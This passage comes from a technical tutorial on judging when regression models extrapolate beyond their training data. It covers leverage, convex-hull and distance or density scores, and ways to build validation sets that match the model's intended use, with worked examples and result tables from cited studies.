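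With 8,000 training runs, the average leverage is 3/8,000, or 0.000375. The corner query has a leverage of about 0.0065, which is 17 times the average and eight times the largest possible value in the band. Its T² is 51, far above the three-standard-deviation limit of about 5.4. The query therefore fails all three rules.

Statisticians call a new combination of ordinary values, such as the corner query, a hidden extrapolation. Dalhousie University's lecture notes *Leverage* show how leverage exposes an unusual combination among ten wooden beams. Beam 4 has a specific gravity of 0.441 and a moisture content of 8.9, and neither is the lowest in the data. But all the other beams with a specific gravity below 0.5 have a moisture content of at least 10.5. The average leverage is 0.3, and beam 4 has a leverage of 0.604, just over twice that.

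Hidden extrapolation is a particular danger when a model is used to search for optimal inputs. Ash and colleagues fitted a linear model to ten measurements from diabetes patients and searched for the inputs with the highest predicted disease progression. The search returned a point with high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol, which is impossible because total cholesterol includes LDL. The point's leverage was 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 in the training data.

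They also trained a set of small neural networks on records from a manufacturer of steel drive shafts. The model's R² for shrinkage was 0.83 on held-out data, but the settings with the best predicted quality did not follow the correlations among the process variables. When Ash and colleagues limited T² during the search, they found much more reasonable settings with nearly the same predicted quality.

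Neither leverage nor Mahalanobis distance can detect the gap. The gap query has a leverage of 1/n, the lowest possible value, so it ranks as the safest point in the square. Both measures are based on an ellipse around the mean, regardless of how the data are arranged inside it. If the data formed a ring, the empty centre would also have a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

The cut-off at the largest training leverage is also sensitive to outliers. A single stray run at (0.9, 0.1) would raise it so far that most points in both empty corners would pass, including those on the opposite side of the band. The other two cut-offs would hardly change.

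Mahalanobis distance also requires enough data to estimate the covariance matrix, which cannot be inverted if there are more input variables than training points. Ash and colleagues mix the matrix with a simpler one that treats the inputs as uncorrelated, which makes the calculation possible but the test more lenient. In their simulations with 100 inputs, the test missed many extrapolated points when the inputs far outnumbered the observations.

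### Membership of the convex hull

The convex hull follows the data more closely than a box or an ellipse. Statisticians have long used it to describe where a regression model applies, as Brooks (1988), in *Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model*, did. Constructing the hull is slow in many dimensions, but testing a single query does not require it. The builder asks whether the query is a weighted average of training points x₁, …, x_N, that is, whether there are weights λᵢ such that

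Σ λᵢ xᵢ = q, Σ λᵢ = 1 and every λᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the test as a search for any solution that satisfies the constraints. If one exists, the query is inside the hull or on its boundary.

The gap query passes because averaging runs at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) would give (0.5, 0.5). The corner query fails because no weighted average of runs in the band lies outside it. Whenever a query fails, some weighted sum of the inputs is larger for the query than for every training point. Many solvers can report its weights, which helps the builder see what is unusual about the query.

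The test cannot detect gaps in the data because the training points it weights and averages can be far from the query. Schweidtmann and colleagues measured the consequences on eight artificial data sets with two inputs. They trained a tanh network on each set and searched for its lowest prediction, first within the hull and then within a tighter boundary learned by a one-class support vector machine, which can exclude holes and gaps.

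| Shape of the data | Error at the optimum within the hull | Error at the optimum within the tighter boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |

On the other three sets, the two boundaries gave almost the same errors. The plain box has no hole, but a few noisy outliers had stretched its hull into areas with hardly any data.

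Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend looking for holes in the data before relying on a convex hull. Their method, persistent homology, links all pairs of training points closer than some distance and gradually increases that distance. Clusters that stay separate or holes that stay open over a wide range of distances are probably real. In the engineer's data, links of about 0.02 would join the runs within each half of the band, but the halves would stay separate until the links reached about 0.14, the width of the gap.

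The method also found holes and a separate cluster in 20-dimensional data from an Italian sulfur recovery plant. It cannot detect the empty space inside the curve of a banana-shaped data set, because that space is open on one side and so does not count as a hole.

### How well these tests predict error

Sahigara and colleagues compared the tests on two neural network regressors that predict how strongly chemicals accumulate in living organisms. Each network had five inputs and was trained on 378 compounds. The table shows the results for 108 compounds from another source. "Extra error", in logarithmic units, is the RMSE on the compounds that failed a test minus the RMSE on those that passed.

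| Test | Failed, network 1 | Extra error | Failed, network 2 | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 2 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Ranges along principal components | 3 | 1.53 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 0.16 | 6 | −0.28 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.37 | 21 | 0.05 |

The range checks identified some very bad predictions by the first network, but such a result can depend on one or two compounds. The hull test rejected 29% and 19% of the compounds, and for the second network those compounds had almost the same error as the rest. It also rejected 23% and 17% of a random test set, again with almost no difference in error. Sahigara and colleagues observed that some rejected compounds were very close to training compounds, while some accepted ones were farther away. They attribute this to tests that exclude the extremes of the data but accept empty regions inside it.

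### Why almost every point is outside the hull when there are many inputs

The hull excluded about a fifth of the random test compounds with only five inputs, and it would exclude practically all of them with 100. The reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. For example, in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, about 63% of the volume is more than 0.99 from the centre.

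A new point can be inside the hull only if every hyperplane through it has training points on both sides. If the point is 0.99 from the centre of the ball, the hyperplane perpendicular to the line from the centre to the point leaves less than one part in 10⁸⁵ of the ball's volume on the outer side. No realistic data set would have a point in that region, so the new point would be outside the hull.

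Balestriero and colleagues state a theorem for training points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them and to 0 if there are fewer. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ points.

This greatly understates the number needed. The 1988 result that Balestriero and colleagues cite concerns whether any of the points falls inside the hull of the others, which happens long before the hull is likely to contain one particular new point. In *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) show that the threshold for the hull to fill nearly all of the volume is roughly d^(d/2) points for a ball and 2.139^d for a solid cube. With d = 100, that is about 10¹⁰⁰ and 10³³ points, so the correction strengthens Balestriero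 and colleagues' case.

They also tested real images. They used ResNet18, an image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, and selected 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. This is the share of test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
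| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

ImageNet had about a million training images, so even a very large data set was too small for its number of coordinates. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

Inputs that are exact linear combinations of others do not make it harder to enclose new points in the convex hull. The difficulty depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues found that Gaussian data confined to a flat four-dimensional space were no harder to enclose when the surrounding space had more dimensions. But data along a single curve became much harder to enclose when the curve wound through more dimensions.

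They conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model will perform, because successful models make nearly all their predictions outside the hull. This is a strong argument against using the hull to explain success in high dimensions. But they only counted points and did not compare errors inside and outside the hull, so the counts cannot rule out a difference in error where both kinds of point are common.

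### Replies to the claim that all learning is extrapolation

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be drawn in a different space. Suppose the training points lie on a circle. A new point on the arc between two neighbouring training points is outside the hull, because the hull's edge is the straight line joining them. If the circle is unrolled into a line, the new point lies between those two points and is therefore inside the hull.

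To unroll real data in this way, Bonnasse-Gahot studied networks that classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on the outputs of those units. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy. In these four- to eight-dimensional spaces, the vast majority of test images were inside the training hull.

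This does not fully settle the dispute, because reducing the number of dimensions can make points look surrounded. Balestriero and colleagues had shown this with the corners of high-dimensional cubes. Each corner is outside the hull of all the others, but eight common methods of plotting the corners in two dimensions placed many of them among their neighbours. The network's preserved accuracy shows that the smaller space keeps what the classifier needs, but that space may still distort the original geometry.

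Bonnasse-Gahot's second result is more useful for validation. In a 16-dimensional space, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. He used hull membership and distance to the nearest training image to predict whether the network would classify each image correctly. Distance was the better predictor, and the effect of hull membership was unreliable across data sets and networks. The network was more likely to misclassify images that were inside the hull but far from any training image, and it usually classified images just outside the hull correctly.

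These were classifiers, but Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion for regression in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*. They studied models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on each atom. When they described each atom's surroundings by two principal components, every test point was inside the training hull, but with 10 to 20 components, almost none were. This was true even for a cluster of 13 gold atoms that kept the same basic structure throughout the simulation.

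In one dataset, Zeni and colleagues found that some test points stayed inside the hull no matter how many components they used. These points were duplicates that a random split had placed in both the training and test sets. The models reached their best accuracy only with enough components to put most test points outside the hull. They also found that whether a test point was inside the hull did not help predict its error, but that error was lower where training points were denser. Their models were linear, so the result does not directly cover neural networks.

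Later work treats the dispute as partly a matter of definition. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation along the curved surface where the data lie and are also extrapolation by the convex-hull definition.

Some extrapolation in high dimensions may also be harmless. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that learning can remain accurate outside the training domain if the target is increasingly smooth in its later inputs. The smoother the target is in an input, the farther the model can safely extrapolate along it. A hull test treats a step outside the data the same way whether the target depends strongly or barely at all on that input. But the theorem is useful only if there is reason to believe that the target has this smoothness.

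### When a hull test is worth running

A builder can check whether a hull test suits a data set by applying it to the random validation set. Nearly all of those points should pass, because they come from the same distribution as the training data. In the engineer's example, only about eight of the 2,000 validation runs would fail, so a failure is a clear warning. If a fifth of the validation points fail, as in Sahigara and colleagues' study, a failure is a much weaker warning. The test is therefore most useful with a few inputs and thousands of training points.

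Reducing a long list of inputs to a few principal components may help. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) suggests keeping the number of components small, but not too small. Zeni and colleagues found that using only two can make every test point look like interpolation.

It also helps to measure how far a point lies outside the hull, not just whether it does. *Everything all at once* describes Antonelli and Zigler's measure for moves away from an observed point, which divides the new point's distance from the hull by the length of the move. This ratio is 0.42/0.63, or about 0.67, for a move from a run at (0.7, 0.7) to the corner query, and zero for a move from the same run to the gap query. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) also uses a graded measure, because predictions just outside the hull may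 still be trustworthy. It measures extrapolation in the network's learned feature space, where a point that lies between training inputs can still fall outside the hull of the training features.

A hull test is most useful in a search over a few inputs. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) describes a search for the best engine settings with a small network. With only range limits, the search returned a combination of fuel mass and engine speed with no data. Adding the hull as a constraint kept the search near the training data. The constraint is linear, which suits optimization software, but *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that it requires a lot of computation when there are many training points. With many inputs, the plain hull may also exclude too many good designs, so that paper considers an enlarged version.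 A false alarm during a search means at most missing a better design, which is often preferable to choosing one that looks good because of prediction error.

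## Measuring distance and density

Ranges, ellipses and convex hulls describe the outline of the training data, so they usually miss a gap inside it. A distance or density score instead compares the query with the individual training points around it. Scoring a query takes five steps:

1. Scale the inputs, usually by dividing each one by its standard deviation in the training set. Otherwise a pressure in pascals would outweigh a temperature in kelvins merely because its numbers are larger.
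2. Choose the space in which to compare points, such as the raw inputs or the network's own features.
3. Compute the score, such as the distance to the nearest training point.
4. Set a threshold beyond which the validation error no longer applies.
5. Check on held-out points that larger scores go with larger errors.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

The engineer's 8,000 training runs lie in an area of 0.32. When points are scattered at random with density ρ, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is 1/(2√ρ), or about 0.003 here. The gap query, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.07 from its nearest run, about 22 times that average. The corner query, (0.9, 0.1), is 0.43 from its nearest run, about 136 times the average. Both distances are far above average, even though the gap query passed the range, leverage and hull tests.

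If a single stray run sat exactly at (0.9, 0.1), the distance there would fall to zero, even if the rest of the corner were empty. Averaging over several neighbours reduces this effect. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses the average distance to the K nearest training points. With K = 10, the stray run would reduce the corner query's score only from about 0.43 to 0.39.

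Linnenbrink and colleagues compare the distances from a set of queries to their nearest training points with the nearest-neighbour distances among the training points. The Wasserstein statistic, which is the area between the two cumulative distance curves, measures how much extrapolation the queries require. If the engineer's queries cover the square evenly, their average distance to the nearest run is about 0.12, compared with 0.003 among the runs, so the statistic is also about 0.12. It would be close to zero for queries from the band.

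### The dissimilarity index and the area of applicability

A distance of 0.07 could be large or small in a data set with other units or another spacing. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a unitless version for ecological maps, the dissimilarity index (DI). After standardizing the inputs, they compute

- Distance between points a and b: d(a, b) = √[ Σⱼ wⱼ² (aⱼ − bⱼ)² ]
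- Index of a query q: DI(q) = minᵢ d(q, xᵢ) / d̄

Here wⱼ is the importance of input j to the model, and d̄ is the average distance over all pairs of training points. An index of 0 means the query matches a training point exactly. An index above 1 means the nearest training point is farther from the query than training points are from each other on average.

The weights reduce the influence of inputs that the model barely uses. Meyer and Pebesma set each weight to the increase in the model's mean squared error when they shuffle that input's values at random. In one of their simulated examples, the index's correlation with the true absolute error was 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without. But Hooker and Mentch criticize this kind of shuffling. In the engineer's data, shuffling x₁ would move many runs into the empty corners, so the weights would depend on the network's predictions there.

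Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold by computing the index of every training point, using its distance to the nearest training point outside its own cross-validation fold. They discard outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile, and take the largest remaining value. Queries with an index at or below this threshold make up the "area of applicability", where Meyer and Pebesma expect the cross-validation error to hold on average.

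The engineer's two inputs have the same standard deviation. With equal weights and random five-fold cross-validation, the threshold is a distance of about 0.0076. Dividing this by the average distance between pairs of runs, about 0.47, gives a threshold index of 0.016. The gap query's index is 0.15, about nine times the threshold, and the corner query's is 0.91, more than fifty times. About 1% of new runs from the band would also exceed the threshold, so an index just above it is only a weak warning.

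Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 artificial mapping tasks. In each, they trained a random forest on 25 to 100 locations in Europe to predict an invented response to climate, whose true value they knew everywhere. The error inside the area of applicability agreed on average with the cross-validation error, and the error outside was much higher. In the example with the correlation of 0.71, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.08, and the true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

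The threshold is partly a convention. In their 2020 preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma used the 95th percentile of the training points' indices, because in their simulations that threshold made the error inside the area match the cross-validation error. The two rules give similar thresholds in the example, 0.59 and 0.64. But the simulations all share one design and one type of model, and Meyer and Pebesma recommend the preprint's rule only "with reservations". Two R packages compute the index, CAST (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, 2024) and waywiser (*waywiser*, 2023).

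### Why a random split gives a smaller area

The threshold depends on the distances between folds, and random folds keep those distances short. Meyer and Pebesma showed this with 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random cross-validation gave an RMSE of 0.019, and the true error inside the area of applicability was 0.022, but that area excluded most of the map. Holding out whole clusters gave an RMSE of 0.036 and a considerably larger area, where the true error was 0.046. The random-split estimate was therefore nearly right, but only for places that closely resembled the samples.

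Near-duplicates make the area even smaller. In the earlier example of 2,000 runs repeated five times each, the nearest neighbour outside a run's fold is almost always one of its own copies, so the threshold is close to zero. Nearly every new query would fall outside the area, even in the middle of the band. Excluding these queries is fair because the random-split error describes accuracy on near-copies.

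Enlarging the area by changing the folds can also be misleading. If the engineer holds out each half of the band in turn, the distances between folds range from 0.14 to almost 0.8, and both queries fall inside the area. Including the gap query is reasonable, since the cross-validation tested predictions at distances greater than 0.07 along the band. But the index measures only how far a query is from the data, not in which direction, so including the corner query is misleading. Every held-out run has nearly equal inputs, and a network could do well in the test without learning anything about how the difference between them affects the output.

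The held-out points in each fold should therefore resemble the points where the model will be used, both in kind and in distance from the training data. Meyer and colleagues offer a way to build folds that match those distances. The next section covers their method as part of constructing validation sets.

### Counting neighbours and estimating density

A query can be close to one isolated training point or to hundreds, and the dissimilarity index can be the same in both cases. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count the training points within the threshold distance of the query. They tested the count on two simulated maps with 100 training locations each. Using cross-validation, they fitted one curve that predicts RMSE from the index and another that predicts it from the count, and then compared the predictions with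 the true RMSE:

| Training locations | R² using the index | R² using the count |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Clustered | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Within the area of applicability, places with few similar training points had errors higher than the cross-validation error. On a real map of plant species in South America, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training sites, so the index alone would have made predictions there look better supported than they were.

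Kernel density estimation replaces the count with a smooth sum. It places a small bump, called a kernel, on each of the n training points and adds up their heights at the query:

p̂(q) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σᵢ K((q − xᵢ)/h)

Here d is the number of inputs, K is the kernel, which sets the shape of the bump, and h is the bandwidth, which sets its width. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a kernel that falls to zero at distance h, so a query farther than h from every training point has a density of zero. The paper's dissimilarity score is 1 − p̂(q)/p̂ₘₐₓ, where p̂ₘₐₓ is the highest density at any training point. The score runs from 0 at the densest training point to 1 where the density is zero.

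The result can depend on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.02 in the engineer's square, both queries score 1. With 0.1, the kernels reach a little way across the gap, and the gap query scores about 0.93. With 0.2, it scores about 0.6, while training runs at the corners of the band beside the gap score about 0.7, so the empty gap looks better covered than places with data. A very small bandwidth can make covered regions look empty, because new points from the band would often have no run within reach.

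Schultz and colleagues set the bandwidth automatically from nearest-neighbour distances. To decide which predictions count as out of domain, they compared the model with a naive one that always predicts the mean of the training targets. A single prediction is in domain if its absolute error is below the targets' mean absolute deviation, and a group of predictions is in domain if its RMSE is below the targets' standard deviation.

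To obtain examples of both kinds, they combined ordinary five-fold cross-validation with a harder test. They sorted the data into two or three clusters, resampled each cluster, and held out one at a time. Every held-out point then had a score and an error, and they chose the cut-off on the score that best balanced two measures. Precision is the share of the points passed by the cut-off that are truly in domain, and recall is the share of truly in-domain points that pass. These are the results for individual predictions by ensembles of neural networks:

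| Data set | Truly in domain | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of impurities in metals | 53% | 85% | 86% |
| Embrittlement of irradiated steel | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Strength of steel | 49% | 64% | 80% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Artificial function | 71% | 98% | 89% |

The score worked well on three of the data sets and moderately on steel strength. For superconductors, the chosen cut-off passed every point, so it gave no warning. The results looked much better when Schultz and colleagues sorted the predictions by score into ten groups. A cut-off then separated the good groups from the bad ones perfectly on all five data sets, but they chose that cut-off on the same groups and acknowledge that this can overfit.

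They also checked the score against chemical knowledge. With training data on steel strength, the score separated copper and aluminium alloys from the original alloys almost perfectly. Separation was harder with the diffusion data. For 95% of the accepted materials to be chemically familiar, the cut-off had to be so strict that it accepted only 20% of the familiar ones.

"Better than naive" is also a weak requirement, because a group can pass with an RMSE just below the targets' standard deviation, which may be many times the validation RMSE. Schultz and colleagues tried stricter error limits with a random forest on the artificial function. A limit of a quarter of the naive level left precision at 97% but reduced recall to 73%. At one hundredth, precision fell to 19%. Density therefore worked well for finding gross failures but poorly for ranking predictions that were all fairly good.

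In *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) pair random forests for 33 materials properties with kernel density checks. They have not validated the method for graph neural networks.

### Training a classifier to separate training inputs from queries

If a sample of real queries exists, the builder can compare it with the training inputs without choosing a distance or a bandwidth. The builder labels the training inputs 0 and the queries 1, without needing target values, then trains a classifier on part of the combined data and tests it on the rest. If the two sets follow the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on new points. A random split is appropriate here because the aim is only to compare the two samples.

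The classifier also estimates the density ratio used for importance weighting. Let c(x) be its estimated probability that an input x is a query. Then

q(x)/p(x) = (number of training inputs / number of queries) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

Suppose the engineer has 8,000 queries that cover the square evenly. An ideal classifier gives c = 0.24 in the band, so the ratio is 0.32, as before, and c = 1 outside it. If the classifier labels everything in the band as training data, it correctly labels all the training runs and 68% of the queries, for an accuracy of 84%.

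High accuracy alone does not prove that there is an empty region. If every query came from the upper half of the band, the best classifier would reach 75% accuracy, even though training runs would surround almost every query. The classifier might also rely on a harmless difference, such as a date stamp. The builder should therefore examine the queries with c close to 1 and check which inputs set them apart.

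The method needs a representative batch of queries. If only eight of the 8,000 queries fall in a corner of the input space, they have little effect on the classifier's training, and it may miss them. If a new kind of query arrives later, the classifier itself would have to extrapolate. When a search uses the regressor to choose queries, they are not available until the regressor has been trained, so the builder has to repeat the check on the search's results.

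### Irrelevant inputs and many dimensions

Inputs that do not affect the target can make distance less useful for identifying empty regions. Suppose the engineer's table had 50 such inputs, each varying independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They would add an average of about 50/6, or 8.3, to the squared distance between two runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 from pair to pair. In the two original inputs, the corner query's average squared distance to the runs is less than 0.2 above that of an ordinary run, so random variation in the irrelevant inputs would hide the difference.

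Distances between points also become more similar as the number of relevant inputs grows. For two random points in a unit cube with d independent inputs, the average distance is about √(d/6), while the standard deviation stays near 0.24. The standard deviation is therefore nearly half the average with two inputs, but only 6% of it with 100. With 100 inputs, the nearest training point is not much nearer than the rest.

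Density is also hard to estimate when there are many inputs. If data are spread evenly through a cube, a smaller cube containing 1% of the points has sides 10% as long with two inputs, 63% as long with ten, and 91% as long with 50. A kernel wide enough to contain any data must then span most of each input's range. The problem is less severe when inputs are correlated, because the data occupy fewer dimensions than there are inputs.

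The effect is milder on real data. Schultz and colleagues repeated their diffusion experiment with between 25 and 1,000 features, using a random forest as the regressor. The harmonic mean of precision and recall was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with the larger sets. They recommend using a modest number of features.

Importance weights help too, although Meyer and Pebesma concede that the weighting lacks a formal statistical argument. An input that barely varied in the training data may get a low weight because the model could not learn its effect. If a query in an empty region changes that input substantially, the weighted distance can understate the query's novelty. A range check on each input is a simple safeguard, and an input that was constant in training needs one anyway because its standard deviation is zero.

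Distances depend on how each input is scaled. A random forest makes essentially the same predictions whether it is trained on x or log x, but the distances between points differ greatly. For example, 1 and 10 are much closer together than 100 and 1,000 on a linear scale, but the two pairs are equally far apart on a logarithmic scale. The right scale depends on how the target responds to the input.

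### Raw inputs or representation space

A builder can also measure distance between the network's features, usually the outputs of its last hidden layer. This is useful for images and molecules, where there may be no sensible distance between raw inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) measures distance this way, using the 300 numbers that a molecular network computes just before its output. Unlike a fixed measure of structural similarity, these features adapt to the property the network predicts. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) similarly describes the trained network as a tool for feature engineering.

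The same adaptation can hide a novel input, as in the earlier example of a network that predicts x₁x₂ from the sum of the inputs alone. The point (0.9, 0.3) is in an empty corner, 0.28 from the nearest run. Its sum is 1.2, the same as that of a run at (0.6, 0.6), so the two points have identical features and the distance between them in representation space is zero. The network predicts 0.36 for both, but the true value at (0.9, 0.3) is 0.27.

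Researchers call this feature collapse. It can happen when a layer ignores some direction in its inputs, or when an unfamiliar input switches off the ReLU units that would have responded to the change. Ignoring a direction is correct if it has no effect on the target anywhere, but dangerous if its effect just doesn't show in the training data, and the training data can be the same in both cases.

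*Adaptive Catalyst Discovery Using Multicriteria Bayesian Optimization with Representation Learning* (2024) reports an example in which an ordinary network's features placed catalysts of different composition close together and unseen catalysts among the training data. A version of the network designed to preserve distances between inputs kept them apart. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but it is consistent with the mechanism.

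Distances in a learned space may also have little to do with chemical similarity. *How Molecular Generative Models Organize Molecular Identity* (2026) compares the two in models that generate molecules. For MolMiner, R² between distance and chemical similarity was 0.33 with one description of the molecules and 0.13 with another. For HierVAE, it was near zero with both. These models are not regressors, and a regressor's features need to track its target rather than general similarity, but the result is a reason not to assume that molecules close together in a learned space are chemically similar.

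The choice of network and layer also matters. Musielewicz, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials*, tested distances for EquiformerV2, a graph network that predicts the energy of molecules on catalyst surfaces. They expected its features to add noise to the distances, because the features change when the structure rotates, although the energy does not. The best-calibrated distance in their comparison used features from a different network, GemNet-OC, trained on the same data.

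They also measured distance atom by atom. The common method first averages the features over all atoms, which can hide something new in one part of the structure. If one atom in 100 has unfamiliar surroundings, the average moves only a hundredth as far as that atom's features.

*Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) warns that a distance is meaningful only if the builder chooses both the features and the metric with care. For a regressor with a few physical inputs, it makes sense to compute distance in both the raw input space and the network's representation space, and to investigate a query that is far from the data in either. Raw distance guards against feature collapse, and representation distance can reveal an unusual combination of inputs even when each input has changed only slightly, though using both produces more false alarms.

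### How well the scores predict error

A distance score can be accurate for groups of predictions but much less reliable for individual ones. Musielewicz and colleagues used about 25,000 structures similar to the training data to convert distance into an expected error. They then sorted less familiar structures into 20 groups by expected error. The groups' actual RMSE followed the expected values closely, with an R² of 0.952. For individual structures, the rank correlation between distance and error was only 0.468. In the group with the largest distances, the expected error was too low, so a safety check based on it could accept predictions that it should reject.

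Some of this scatter is unavoidable. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 near the data and 3 farther away. If we pick one prediction at random from each group, the distant one will have the smaller absolute error about one time in five, and even a perfect score would rank those pairs wrongly.

Meyer and Pebesma found the same contrast on their simulated maps. To turn the index into an expected error, they repeated cross-validation with progressively fewer clusters as folds, so that the held-out points lay farther from the training points each time, and fitted a rising curve to the RMSE. In one clustered example, the curve had an R² of 0.83 on groups of ten neighbouring index values. Across all 972 simulations, the expected error explained much less of the variation in true error within the area of applicability (average R² of 0.21).

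These simulations were favourable to distance scores because the response was a clear function of the inputs and most of the error came from regions without training data. When targets are noisy or the model lacks a relevant input, most of the error comes from other sources. In the earlier example with two versions of the simulation code, the error was 2 even at a distance of zero.

Distance scores give false alarms where the function is simple. If the engineer's true function is a plane and the network has learned its slope in both directions, the prediction at (0.9, 0.1) is exact, but the point's dissimilarity index is still 0.91. The far planets in Aguilar and colleagues' experiment would also have high distance scores, yet linear regression on logarithms predicted their orbital periods well. But if a function oscillates between neighbouring training points, errors can be large even at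 small distances.

Meyer and Pebesma therefore treat a high index as a sign that the prediction's accuracy is unknown, not that the prediction is wrong.

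## Building a validation set that matches the intended use

Held-out points are needed to measure how large a model's errors are at a given distance from the data, because a distance score measures only how far away a query is. The held-out points must be about as far from the training points as the queries will be from the full data set, and in similar directions. The builder therefore has to describe the query distribution before choosing a split.

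### Describing the queries

A description of the intended use should cover the range of each input, the combinations of inputs that can occur, and roughly how often each kind of query will come up. The builder should also note whether people or a search program will choose the queries. A log of past requests is the best starting point. If nobody knows how people will use the model, the builder can write down two or three plausible distributions and report an error for each.

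The intended use often determines which split is appropriate. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) compares models that imitate fluid simulations. In one data set, each case combines a schedule for ramping up the inflow with a level of inflow. Under a random split, the schedules in the validation set also appear in the training set at other levels. The resulting score is right for a user who will run known schedules at new levels, but a user with new schedules needs a split that holds out whole schedules.

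### Blocks and ranges

A block split cuts a map, a timeline or the input space into contiguous pieces and holds out one piece at a time. For a forecasting model, the builder should hold out the most recent data, because a random split would put measurements from just before and just after each validation point in the training set. A single recent period may be unusual, so it is better to hold out several periods in turn and train each time only on earlier data.

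Holding out one end of an input's range simulates queries beyond that end. The difficulty of this test depends on how the system's behavior changes there. The flow study held out the 15 cases with the fastest wafer rotation from one data set and the 200 cases with the fastest inflow from another. In the first data set, the equations are linear in the speed of the boundary, so faster rotation mainly rescales flows already in the training data. In the second, faster inflow changes the dynamics of the wake, so a good score on the first test would be weak evidence that the network will do well on the second.

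Extrapolation can also be harder at one end of an input's range than at the other. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) describes networks that predict how a substance diffuses. They are trained on scaled times from 0.001 to 0.009 and tested progressively farther outside that window, where an exact solution gives the true values. Extrapolating backwards is harder because the solution has increasingly fine structure at earlier times and becomes smoother at later ones. Holding out only the latest times would probably underestimate the error at the earliest.

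A held-out block also has to be contiguous in a space that matters to the function being learned. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small language model to add or multiply two whole numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary. They held out 4,096 of the 16,384 possible pairs in three ways: at random, as a block of pairs with similar binary digits, and as a square in which both numbers were between 32 and 95. The table shows how often the model got every digit of the answer right.

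| Held-out pairs | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 98.9% |
| Similar digits | 100% | 97.5% |
| Similar values | 93.7% | 94.3% |

Numbers with similar binary digits can have very different values, so the held-out pairs with similar digits were scattered by value among the training pairs. Only the held-out square left a real gap in the range of values. The model produced digits rather than a single number, but Maltoni and Ferrara argue that it solved the task internally as a regression on the values.

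### Clusters and extreme targets

Many data sets have no natural blocks. For materials, Meredig and colleagues proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, which finds groups automatically using k-means, an algorithm that places k centres among the points and assigns each point to its nearest centre. The builder then holds out each cluster in turn, which imitates a search for a new class of material. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of predicting copper-based superconductors from data on all other superconductors.

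They also point out that the clusters can differ in size by orders of magnitude. If one cluster contains 8,000 of 10,000 points, holding it out leaves 2,000 for training, and the error may be large just because the training set is small. Durdy and colleagues recommend transforming the data with a radial basis function before clustering, which made the clusters more even in size. Another safeguard is to train a control model on 2,000 points drawn at random from the whole data set. Sun and colleagues used this kind of control in their storm experiment, with a training set reduced by the same amount. If the control does much better on the held-out cluster, the small training set cannot fully explain the error.

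The clusters also depend on how the builder represents the materials. A chemically distinct group may still be surrounded by training data, as the tests on held-out elements showed. The builder should therefore measure the distances from each held-out cluster to the remaining points before calling the test extrapolation.

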